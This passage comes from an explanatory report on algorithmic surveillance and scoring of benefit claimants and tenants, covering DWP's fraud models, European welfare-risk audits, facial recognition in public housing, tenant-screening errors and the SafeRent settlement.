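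Others may avoid services altogether. For *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks interviewed parents in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores families after someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The score draws on records of a family's use of public services. Parents worried that asking for help would count against them, and Eubanks warns that this fear could keep families from services they need, but her interviews cannot show how many stayed away. Large numbers left benefit programmes in Indiana and Arkansas when checks became harder, but most did so because of problems with paperwork, and nobody counted how many left to avoid being watched.

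### Why people stay, and who is missing

Cheon and Erickson asked mainly about technology and rules, so their interviews reveal little about why people stay in these jobs. They cite research on Amazon by the sociologist Steven Vallas and colleagues, who conclude that this kind of tracking works particularly well on people who are not used to stable employment and have no other job options. They also cite a study of British warehouses that links workers' experience to scarce local jobs, temporary work agencies and benefit sanctions. These sanctions cut payments to claimants who fail to meet conditions such as looking for work, which makes quitting riskier for such workers.

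The 16 interviewees are an unusual group. All of them used online forums, 13 were in their twenties and none was a manager. Many others refused to take part. Some suspected that the researcher worked for Amazon, some mentioned confidentiality agreements, and some said they had no energy left to talk, even for a $30 gift card. The interviews therefore probably missed the most exhausted people and those with the most to fear from speaking.

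The large European survey covered only people who lived in private households and spoke a national language of the country, so it left out many recent migrants and people living in hostels. All the surveys above concern paid work, so they provide no evidence on tenants or benefit claimants.

A survey of current workers misses those who left because of the monitoring, as at the Chinese car plant. Suppose a system strains 40 of a site's 100 workers, and half of those 40 leave for other jobs. A survey would then find strain in 20 of the remaining 80, or 25 percent. At a second site with the same system but no other employers nearby, all 40 would stay, still under strain. The survey there would find 40 percent, although the system had strained the same number of people at both sites.

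## Audits of fraud scores used on benefit claimants

Benefit agencies record whom their software flags and what staff then find. An auditor with access to those records can work out how often the flags are right and which groups bear most of the mistakes. Few agencies release enough data for this, so the audits below vary widely in what they can establish.

### How a fraud score is built

Most fraud scores start from past cases. The agency labels each case, for example 1 if staff found something wrong with the claim and 0 if they did not. It then chooses features, which are facts it will know about every new claim, such as the claimant's age, rent or number of recent addresses. A learning program looks for combinations of features that often went with a label of 1. It produces a formula that turns the features of a new claim into a score between 0 and 1.

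The agency ranks new claims by fraud score and sets a cut-off. Staff look for evidence on claims above the cut-off and decide what to do. A lower cut-off catches more wrong claims, but it also means checking more honest people and takes more staff time.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a fraud score for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can request an advance, which they later repay. According to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department trained a model on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. An employee reviews high-risk requests before any money is paid. DWP does not disclose the model's features, the amount of training data or the number of requests scored. Trendall (2026),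 in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 redacted fields in the record and reports that the department thinks publishing the details could help fraudsters.

### How past suspicion becomes a prediction

The labels come from investigations, so they depend on whom investigators chose to investigate. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 claims each, and 300 claims in each are wrong. Investigators distrust the first neighbourhood and check 2,000 claims there, but only 500 in the second. If they pick claims at random within each neighbourhood, they will find about 60 wrong claims in the first and 15 in the second. If the agency labels every unchecked claim as correct, its data will contain four times as many wrong claims from the first neighbourhood. The program will give people there higher scores, investigators will check more of them, and the next round of training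 data will contain the same pattern.

Training only on investigated claims would solve the problem in this example, because the error rate among checked claims is 3 percent in both places. But real investigators choose claims based on tip-offs, hunches and missing documents, not at random. If they investigate single mothers on slight suspicion and single men only on strong evidence, a larger share of the men's cases will turn out to be wrong, and the program will score men as riskier. The distortion can favour the group that investigators distrust. Checking some claims at random avoids it, but those checks find fewer wrong claims, so agencies are reluctant to do many.

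A label can also be wrong. DWP counts a flag on an advance as correct if the employee then refuses the request, so someone who was entitled to the money but failed to convince the employee would count as a fraud the model had caught.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 3 percent of 100,000 claims are wrong, and that a tool flags 80 percent of the wrong claims and 5 percent of the correct ones.

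| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 4,850 | 7,250 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 92,150 | 92,750 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 7,250 flagged claims, 2,400 are wrong, so the precision is 33 percent. The tool flags only one correct claim in 20, but there are 32 times as many correct claims as wrong ones.

Staff who checked 7,250 claims at random would find about 218 wrong ones. The tool finds 11 times as many, but two thirds of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Agencies will usually quote the elevenfold improvement, and campaign groups the share of people wrongly flagged. Precision also falls when fraud is less common. If only 1 percent of the claims were wrong, the same tool would have a precision of 14 percent.

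A British tool for checking housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, had about the precision shown in the table. In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported official figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained. About two thirds of the claims that the tool had marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people had gone through an unnecessary check. In a pilot, 64 percent of the flagged claims had been wrong, nearly twice the share in real use. A flag led to a review of the claim, which is much less serious than an automatic accusation from Michigan's MiDAS, where precision was about 7 percent.

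### The Universal Credit advances model

In July 2025 DWP published its own audit of the advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It covers requests the model scored in the year to March 2025, with one chosen at random for anyone who made several. For each group, DWP calculated how likely the model was to flag people and how likely an employee was to refuse a flagged request, then divided each figure by the one for a comparison group. In the table, 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group.

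| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (could be chance) |
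| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is striking, but people over 65 made up only 0.1 percent of the data because most of them cannot claim Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 matters more. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and the flags were much less likely to be right. As a result, legitimate requests from people aged 55 to 65 were about three times as likely to be flagged.

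DWP treats a result as good if the model flags a group's requests more often than the comparison group's and employees also refuse more of the flagged ones, or if both rates are lower. The reasoning is that the model then flags a group more often where employees refuse more of its flagged requests. But the test ignores the size of the differences. Couples pass it because the model flagged their requests 83 percent as often as single people's, and employees refused the flagged ones 24 percent as often. Together, these figures mean that a couple's request was about a fifth as likely to be both flagged and refused. Yet a couple with a legitimate request was about as likely to face a check as a single person with one.

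The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge. The model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and employees refused about the same proportion of flagged requests in both groups. This could happen if fraud is more common among requests made in the name of a foreign national. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request can resemble genuine ones from a group whose members are no more dishonest than anyone else.

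Even so, honest foreign claimants face more checks. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests from one group are fraudulent and 450 of 10,000 from another. If a tool catches 80 percent of the fraud in each group, and 20 percent of its flags are correct in each, it flags 800 requests from the first group and 1,800 from the second. It wrongly flags 6.5 percent of the honest requests in the first group and 15 percent in the second. The agency could equalise these percentages only by making the flags less reliable for one group or by catching less of its fraud. When rates of fraud differ, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness, so somebody has to choose which to apply.

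The audit could not test for differences by race, sex or disability because too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's optional questions about themselves. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, argued that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A minister had earlier said, in an answer on the website Parallel Parliament, that bias screening of DWP's models had found no areas of concern. After the 2025 audit, DWP still had minimal concerns about discrimination, but it acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

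DWP does not publish the model's precision, but it reports that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. It describes this sample as a mix, in equal proportions, of requests the model rated high and low risk. If half the sample had been high-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, so DWP must have either sampled the same fraction of each group or corrected for the different sampling rates.

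DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5 percent of the £0.8 billion paid. If a similar share of requests were fraudulent, the model's precision was at most about 22 percent. It could have been higher if other controls stopped a lot of fraud before payment, because the estimate covers only money that was paid out.

In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the DWP's most senior official wrote that employees had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years (Schofield, 2025). At a precision of 22 percent, the model would also have flagged more than 8,000 legitimate requests a year.

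The check was short for most of these people, with a median delay of one day for flagged requests that an employee approved. Requests that no fraud control had flagged went through the same day. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and long delays matter because people ask for advances when they have run out of money. A refused claimant can apply again, and the refusal does not decide the main claim. The previous system was more burdensome for most claimants, because DWP required all of them to attend an interview before it paid an advance.

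### Rotterdam and Sweden

Journalists have used data on individual people to audit two European systems. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people near the top. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), published by WIRED with the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, is an audit of this model. The journalists obtained the model and the records of 12,707 past investigations on which the city had trained it. The model used 315 features, including some that recorded caseworkers' impressions of a person.

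The journalists changed one characteristic of a made-up claimant at a time and recalculated the score. Being a woman, being young, having children or speaking poor Dutch each raised it. This method shows how each characteristic affects the score, but finding out how many people Rotterdam wrongly investigated would require the results of the investigations that followed from the scores. The city's own performance figures for the model were poor, and one AI researcher who examined them for the article compared the model to random guessing. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's audit office warned about the risk of biased results. It gave the journalists more access than any other city they approached.

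The Swedish audit had better data. Sweden's social insurance agency had used machine learning since 2013 to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* (2024) analysed records of 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

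The random group shows how often claimants in general made mistakes, which past investigations in Rotterdam could not show. The journalists compared the two groups and found that the model selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree too often, and was more likely to select them wrongly. The agency said its system complied with Swedish law and declined to explain how the model worked, saying people could use the information to avoid detection. A government inspectorate had criticised the system on equal treatment grounds in 2018, and the agency had rejected that analysis too. The data are from a single year, and the model may have changed since.

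### France and Denmark

The audits in France and Denmark used code and documents, not records of outcomes. The French family benefits fund gives every household that receives its payments a score between 0 and 1, and a high score can lead to an inspection. In 2023 La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, published an analysis of versions of the code used between 2010 and 2018. Having a low income, being unemployed, living in a poor neighbourhood, spending a large part of one's income on rent, and working while receiving a disability allowance all raised the score.

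The fund replied that the score is meant to find overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes, and that a human inspector carries out each check. Honest mistakes could explain why poorer people score higher. People on means-tested benefits have to report their income frequently, and those whose income changes from month to month have more chances to get it wrong. Overpayments could therefore be more common among them even if they are as honest as everyone else. But the higher scores also mean that the least secure households face the most inspections, and nobody can tell from the code alone how many of those inspections found nothing.

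*Coded Injustice* (Amnesty International, 2024) examines the Danish authority that pays most of the country's benefits and uses up to 60 models to find cases to investigate. One model looks for people who may be living with a partner while claiming as single, and another for people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty read documents on four models and interviewed claimants, some of whom described living in fear of an investigation. It argued that the use of citizenship and foreign ties discriminates against migrants. The authority disagreed and rejected Amnesty's description of the system as social scoring. It did not give Amnesty the outcome data needed for a statistical audit, so the Danish evidence shows what kinds of personal data the models use but not their error rates.

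### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Dutch cities had reason to be careful after the national childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the city's experiment.

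The model, Smart Check, was meant to screen new welfare applications and pick out those that needed a closer look. It used 15 features and left out nationality and gender. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the plan.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In the city's tests, the first version wrongly flagged men and people with a migration background more often than others, although it had no direct information on sex or migration background. Other features can stand in for a missing one, as address history might for a recent move from abroad. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others, which removed most of the difference in tests on old cases.

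In 2023 the city tested the model on real applications, alongside caseworkers' usual decisions. The bias returned, but Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It would also have sent more applicants for investigation than the caseworkers did, and it was no better at identifying those who warranted it. The city had hoped for fewer and better-targeted investigations, and it ended the project that November.

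Amsterdam's result is the best available comparison of a fraud model with the staff it was meant to help, but it comes from one small trial. The city's correction worked on past cases but failed on new ones, possibly because the people who applied during the trial differed from those caseworkers had previously chosen to investigate. An audit before launch would have missed this failure, and other cities could easily have stopped testing at that stage because the results on past cases were good.

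### Fraud losses, savings and staff decisions

Agencies defend these systems by citing the money they lose to overpayments. British benefit overpayments came to £9.9 billion in the year to March 2026, or 3.2 percent of spending, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). For Universal Credit the rate was 8.5 percent, down from a peak of 14.7 percent in 2021–22. Fraud accounts for only part of these overpayments. Officials' mistakes led to £1.0 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024–25, according to Beyond the Vote's summary (2026) of a report by MPs. A score designed only to detect fraud will not identify people who are receiving too little.

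The argument for using software to detect fraud is that it saves money. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) cites an official estimate that data analysis could save the British government up to £6 billion a year. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, advises caution because the estimate leaves out the cost of achieving the savings. It also found that savings so far were modest.

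The advances model accounts for only a small part even of that, with direct savings that Schofield put at less than £5 million over three years. Before DWP introduced the model and other controls, auditors estimated that advances fraud had cost around £100 million to £150 million over 18 months. DWP says the model helped to cut the problem by more than half, and Schofield credits the controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud than the model caught directly. That may be true, since a known check can deter people from trying, but DWP has no programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. DWP did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

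Reviews by staff have brought in far more. Since 2022 DWP has run Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* reports that by March 2025 they had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million. That is about £500 per review. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the programme's earmarked funding at £447 million over the three years to March 2025. On those figures, the reviews saved about £1.30 for each pound of funding, although some of their savings will arrive later.

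DWP's method of counting savings makes it hard to tell how much of the money claimants were entitled to. The total includes future overpayments that the department thinks it has prevented, based on assumptions about how long they would have continued. The National Audit Office notes that the total also includes savings from people suspected of closing their claims because a check had begun. Some of these people will have been cheating, but others may have been entitled to the money and given up, as many families did in Indiana. The method would count both groups' closed claims as savings.

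Agencies also stress that a person makes the final decision. DWP has thought about this more carefully than most. Employees who review advances do not see a risk score or know that the model sent them the case, and some of their cases come from a random control group, so they have less reason to assume fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by comparison, raised debts automatically. A good reviewer can prevent a wrongful refusal, but by then the claimant has already had to wait and produce evidence. Reviewers also do not affect whom the model sends them, so if it flags people aged 55 to 65 too often, these people will face more checks however fair each decision is.

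### British practice in late 2026

DWP wants to use machine learning to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported on 19 November 2026 that the department was testing a model to do this. The reviews began in February 2022 with seven staff, and the department plans to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on them. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

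A good model could spare many people a review. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 percent of reviewed claims are incorrect. Then 920,000 of the first 1.15 million reviews were of correct claims. If a model doubled the precision to 40 percent, staff could find the same number of incorrect claims with half as many reviews. DWP could instead keep the number of reviews the same and look for more overpayments, which would spare fewer honest claimants a review. Its savings targets give it a reason to do this.

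*Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped another form of monitoring, a plan to let officials see the savings of people trying to claim Universal Credit. This check would test an eligibility rule directly, because savings above a legal limit disqualify a claimant. A fraud score can instead rely on traits that do not disqualify anyone, such as being young or foreign. The check would probably produce fewer false positives, but it would expose the finances of every claimant it covered, including those nobody suspected. In 2025 DWP was also developing a check in which claimants could choose to let it view their bank balance. How free that choice would be in practice depends on what happens to the claims of people who refuse.

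These developments seem at first to conflict with what the government told Parliament a month earlier. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of these referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The government replied on 22 October 2026 that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave no figures on referrals or their outcomes.

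The answer can be literally true even if a model decides which people face a check. The advances model scores requests for an advance, which DWP treats as separate from the claim, and passes them to an employee who approves or declines a payment. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct and can also find underpayments, so DWP can describe it as something other than a fraud investigation. An employee who becomes suspicious during either check may refer the person to investigators, but the word "directly" in the answer would exclude that route.

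The department has drawn narrow distinctions before. In July 2025 a minister replied to another question that DWP did not use the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool", and in the same answer called the advances model an effective fraud prevention control (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025).

DWP may also have stopped using the advances model by October 2026. Trendall reported in April that it was still in use, and in July the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness. If the model was still in use, the department could have answered part of Spencer's question by comparing age groups, as it did in its audit for 2024–25.

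## Investigations of surveillance and scoring in rented housing

Most evidence about monitoring in rented housing comes from journalists, government auditors and lawsuits, which can uncover cases but seldom show how common they are. The records are spread across private landlords, software companies and the roughly 3,300 local agencies that run American public housing. By contrast, an auditor can test a benefit agency's fraud score because the agency holds both the flags and the results of the checks.

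### Cameras in public housing

For the investigation that described Melanie Otis and Tania Acabou, MacMillan contacted more than 85 housing authorities that had accepted federal safety grants and planned to spend them on cameras, and 60 replied. He also interviewed residents and legal aid lawyers and read court records. Of 41 authorities that had bought cameras with a grant, 11 said their systems included facial recognition, and six planned to use it. These authorities had all sought money for cameras, so the figures do not represent public housing in general.

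Twenty-seven authorities disclosed how many cameras and residents they had, and the average was one camera for every 14 residents. Rolette, a small town in North Dakota, had 107 cameras for up to 100 residents, which is close to the ratio in New York's Rikers Island jails. The ratio doesn't account for the size of the area that cameras cover, so an authority with a few tenants spread over several buildings can have a high ratio. It also doesn't measure how often anyone looks at the footage.

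In Steubenville, the housing authority used footage in court to help evict a man who had spat in a hallway and a woman who had taken a cart from a shared laundry room. Its director said other factors had contributed in both cases, and that "people choose to get evicted by their actions". The security director in New Bedford said his team was usually running video investigations of 10 to 15 people. He argued this protects tenants who follow the rules from people living there without paying rent and from guests who have not been checked for past offences.

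Software lets staff carry out such investigations with little effort. In Acabou's case, staff marked the area beside her front door in the recorded video, and the program found every moment when something moved there. Her property manager then suspected that her ex-husband was leaving by the back door, and pointed a portable camera at it.

The grants came from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which funds public housing. A HUD spokeswoman said the department never meant the grants to help punish tenants for breaking their leases, but that this use did not violate the grant terms. In April 2023, after the newspaper showed HUD its findings, the department barred future recipients from spending the grants on facial recognition. Authorities that already had the technology could keep using it.

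Nobody knows how many evictions the cameras have caused. Princeton University's Eviction Lab counted at least 5,576 evictions by public housing authorities in 10 states and 34 cities in 2022, about twice as many as in 2021. A federal ban on many evictions ended in late 2021, which probably explains much of the increase. Lawyers in some places with newer cameras told MacMillan they were seeing video in more of their cases. Eviction counts also don't include tenants who agreed to leave, as Acabou did.

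### What ten housing agencies asked for

GAO studied advertising platforms, tenant screening, rent-setting software and facial recognition for its July 2025 report. It interviewed 12 companies that sell these tools, four industry associations, five advocacy groups, two organisations that help victims of housing discrimination, four federal agencies and 10 public housing agencies. GAO chose the housing agencies to vary in size, region and use of facial recognition, but warns that their answers cannot represent all 3,300 public housing agencies.

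All 10 housing agencies, and three of the four industry associations, said facial recognition can make buildings safer by limiting entry to tenants and their authorised guests. Advocacy groups worried that the software makes more mistakes with some groups, particularly Black women, and could lock them out of their own homes. They also feared that landlords would pass tenants' images to the police, or use them to fine or evict tenants, without their consent. The companies attributed errors to poor lighting, facial expressions, partly covered faces and old photographs.

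The housing agencies all wanted more guidance from HUD.

| Subject | Agencies that asked | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | 6 of 10 | What they may do besides control entry, and whether they may give data to the police |
| Consent | 6 of 10 | Whether a sign is enough, whether they need written consent, and what to do if a tenant refuses |
| Data | 5 of 10 | For example, how long to keep a tenant's image after the tenant moves out |
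| Accuracy | 1 of 10 | How to reduce errors |

Six agencies were unsure how to obtain consent for face scanning, though all of them thought the technology useful. When a tenant objects to a scan, local staff decide what to do.

HUD told housing agencies in a September 2023 letter to balance security against privacy, but did not explain how. GAO recommended more detailed written guidance. HUD officials said they had no plans to provide it, because they wanted to preserve local agencies' autonomy and because surveying 3,300 agencies about their needs would strain the department's resources. GAO replied that the risks were already well documented, so HUD could write the guidance without a survey.

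### The tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers

Atlantic Plaza Towers has about 700 rent-stabilised flats in two buildings in Brownsville, Brooklyn. In July 2018 the owner, Nelson Management Group, applied to New York State for permission to install a facial recognition entry system. It needed permission because state law treats such a system as a change in services to rent-regulated tenants. State officials confirmed that they had never handled such an application, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019).

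In May 2019 more than 130 Brooklyn tenants filed a legal objection to their landlord's application to install facial recognition. They disputed his argument that biometric data are the same as a photograph and objected to his having unlimited control over the data (Legal Services NYC, *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord’s Application to Install Facial Recognition*, 2019). They also argued that the scanner would breach their leases. Their lawyer, Samar Katnani, told CityLab (2019) that the landlord had made clear nobody could opt out.

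Even a fairly accurate system would have regularly refused tenants entry. If 1,500 people lived in the towers, each came home twice a day and the system wrongly rejected 1 percent of attempts, it would turn tenants away about 30 times a day. If most of the errors fell on a minority of tenants, some of them could be refused entry every week.

The landlord said his only aim was security. Tenants replied that the buildings already had cameras, which staff sometimes used to catch people committing minor infractions. Some suspected the system was meant for the wealthier tenants they expected to replace them. Katnani argued that such surveillance was a form of harassment designed to remove rent-stabilised tenants.

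Gothamist's *Brooklyn landlord does about face facial recognition plan* describes how the company's president, Robert Nelson, arrived unexpectedly at a tenants' meeting later in 2019 and said he was dropping the plan. The tenants had succeeded by objecting, although moving out would have meant giving up a regulated rent. They had free lawyers, press coverage and politicians who were already proposing new laws. Above all, the landlord needed the state's permission, so the tenants could formally object before he installed anything, a procedure most American tenants don't have.

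Because Nelson withdrew, the state never ruled on the tenants' arguments, and Katnani said there was little legal precedent on facial recognition in residential buildings. The case drew attention partly because the tenants won, and protests that failed elsewhere would be harder to find.

### Whether cameras reduce crime

There is little evidence that cameras have reduced crime in public housing. The 10 agencies in GAO's study said they believed facial recognition helps, but they gave no crime figures. Richmond was more specific, saying that cameras helped solve 10 of 14 killings, but it did not say how many the police would have solved without them. Solving more killings may deter others, but Richmond's figure does not show whether it did.

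Officials in Scott County, Virginia, spent a $250,000 grant on 80 cameras and uploaded photographs of everyone they had banned from public housing. By the time MacMillan reported on the system, it had made one match, correctly identifying a man banned over a domestic violence incident involving a resident. Staff asked him to leave and alerted the sheriff. That may have protected the resident, but one match cannot show how reliable the system is.

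IPVM, a company that researches surveillance products, tested a camera from Verkada, which made the systems in Scott County and Steubenville. About 15 percent of the camera's matches were wrong, and up to 85 percent were wrong when people wore masks or stood at an angle. Verkada replied that its cameras were more than 99 percent accurate in its own tests, and that IPVM had not used the most precise setting. Neither company's tests show how often the cameras make mistakes in a real building, where most passers-by are not on a banned list.

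Some tenants told MacMillan they were glad to have more cameras, while many complained that the systems "don't work". A 2024 white paper from the University of Michigan's Ford School notes that housing agencies with few resources value the round-the-clock coverage and the impression of oversight that cameras give. Tenants may feel safer even if crime does not fall.

A fair test of cameras would compare them with other uses of the same money as well as with doing nothing. Until 2002, a federal programme gave public housing more than $100 million a year for security and for services such as drug rehabilitation. The grants that partly replaced it provide $10 million a year, mainly for equipment such as cameras, doors and lighting. Steubenville's director said she would like to do more to help tenants but had no money for new services.

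### How errors get into a tenant's report

Tenant screening affects people when they apply to rent a home. A screening company searches for credit, income, eviction and criminal records that appear to match the applicant. Some companies then use machine learning to turn these records into a score.

Many errors arise when a screening company matches applicants to records. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applicants have an eviction record, and that the company matches names so loosely that it attaches somebody else's eviction record to 2 percent of the other 9,800. It will wrongly report evictions for 196 people, so only about 51 percent of its eviction reports will be correct. *AI + Tenant Screening*, a brief from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, cites journalists who identified hundreds of federal lawsuits over such mismatches.

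The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2021 that matching records to people by name alone did not meet the legal standard of accuracy. It withdrew that opinion in May 2025, but the underlying law remains in force.

Other errors come from old or incomplete records. Federal agencies alleged that the company AppFolio reported eviction and arrest records more than seven years old, and that TransUnion's screening business reported sealed or incorrect eviction records. They accused another group of companies of presenting traffic violations as criminal records and letting customers edit reports without proper checks. These cases ended in settlements or agreed court orders, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

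An accurate record can also mislead. In some places, tenants who withhold rent to force repairs can explain this to a judge only if the landlord files to evict them. The filing can stay on their record for years even if the judge dismisses the case, so a tenant who withheld rent to get repairs may look like a bad risk to the next landlord.

Mikhail Arroyo was disabled, and his mother wanted him to live near her so that she could care for him. The landlord refused him after a screening tool called CrimSafe reported a criminal record, although the only charge against him, for theft, had been dismissed. A federal court in Connecticut ruled against CrimSafe's maker, CoreLogic, on a claim under the credit reporting law, but for the company on the claim of housing discrimination. The plaintiffs appealed.

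### Why landlords use the scores

Landlords have good reasons to check applicants, since a tenant who stops paying can cost them months of rent. Industry groups told GAO that software can catch false names, false Social Security numbers and forged pay stubs. Checking whether a pay stub is real establishes a fact that the applicant can dispute, while predicting whether someone will pay may rely on thousands of other people's records.

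More than 90 percent of landlords require applicants to go through screening, according to a 2017 survey by TransUnion, which sells screening services. The Leadership Conference argues that landlords often take the results at face value. A landlord has little reason to question a score if many people want the flat. With 20 applicants, rejecting a reliable one by mistake costs almost nothing, because another is waiting, but accepting one who doesn't pay can be expensive. When flats stand empty, the landlord loses rent with each mistaken rejection, and so has more reason to question a score.

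One company told GAO that it lets applicants see their information and add an explanation before they apply, and three said they correct mistakes when a renter or owner reports them. Applicants can report a mistake only if they find out about it, and by then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else.

### The SafeRent settlement

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. She had a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years and a co-signer with a high credit score. The screening company SafeRent Solutions gave her a low score, the application failed, and she had to take a more expensive flat.

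She and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. They argued that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to housing while ignoring the voucher, and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them, says public agencies pay, on average, more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. On a rent of $2,000, the agency would pay about $1,460 and the tenant about $540. Old credit card debt, which might be a reason to doubt that a tenant can pay $2,000 a month, is a weaker reason to doubt that she can pay $540.

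SafeRent replied that it should not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decisions. The Justice Department and HUD supported the plaintiffs, and in July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claim proceed. The same argument over who made the decision arises when employers blame a background check.

SafeRent agreed to a $2.275 million settlement, which the court finally approved in November 2024. One of the two groups it covers is Black and Hispanic voucher holders who were refused housing in Massachusetts because of their score, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024). For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, as Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million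 Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) explains.

The settlement changed what the company sells, which few investigations achieve. But it ended the case before a trial could establish how well the score predicted unpaid rent, or whether it was less accurate for voucher holders.

### Rental applications in Australia

About a third of Australian households rent. A team led by Sophia Maalsen of the University of Sydney found 57 software products for rental housing in use in Australia in early 2025. The team's report for the Australian Housing and Urban Research Institute, *Implications of tenant data collection in housing* (2026), covers the data these products collect and the law that applies to them. Some of the products rank applicants. The University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) describes one application form with about 50 fields, including some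 about the applicant's lifestyle.

Renters seldom learn how the software weighs their income, rental history or the completeness of their form, so they cannot correct a mistake. Australia's Privacy Act exempts small businesses, including many estate agents and software providers. One estate agent told the researchers that agents were expected to check tenant databases when choosing a tenant.

The researchers also found benefits. Software sped up applications and communication, and agents said it helped them comply with data rules. In social housing, it can help staff identify the applicants in greatest need. Much the same technology can move a vulnerable family up a waiting list or down a private landlord's list, so the purpose of a ranking matters as much as its accuracy. The research shows what the products collect and what their users think of them, but not how many people the products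 wrongly kept out of a home.

### The disparate-impact rule

A screening score can harm one racial group more than another without using race. American lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, which helps in cases about software because an algorithm's effects are easier to show than its designer's motives.

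HUD set out how to judge disparate-impact claims in a 2013 rule, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The first Trump administration issued a rule more favourable to defendants in 2020, but a court blocked it, and HUD restored the 2013 approach in 2023. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 14 January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to remove its rule and leave the matter to the courts.

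HUD argues that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, so HUD's own rule carries little weight. The president also argues in his order that such liability pushes businesses towards racial balancing. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), 32 senators replied that the 2013 rule lets defendants justify their policies, and that the Supreme Court has already settled whether such claims are lawful. They asked HUD to withdraw the proposal.

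The proposal was still pending in September 2026, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule since. On 17 September, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of fair housing groups (NFHA, 2026). If HUD removes the rule, tenants will still be able to sue under the 2015 ruling, but they will lose the settled steps for proving a claim.

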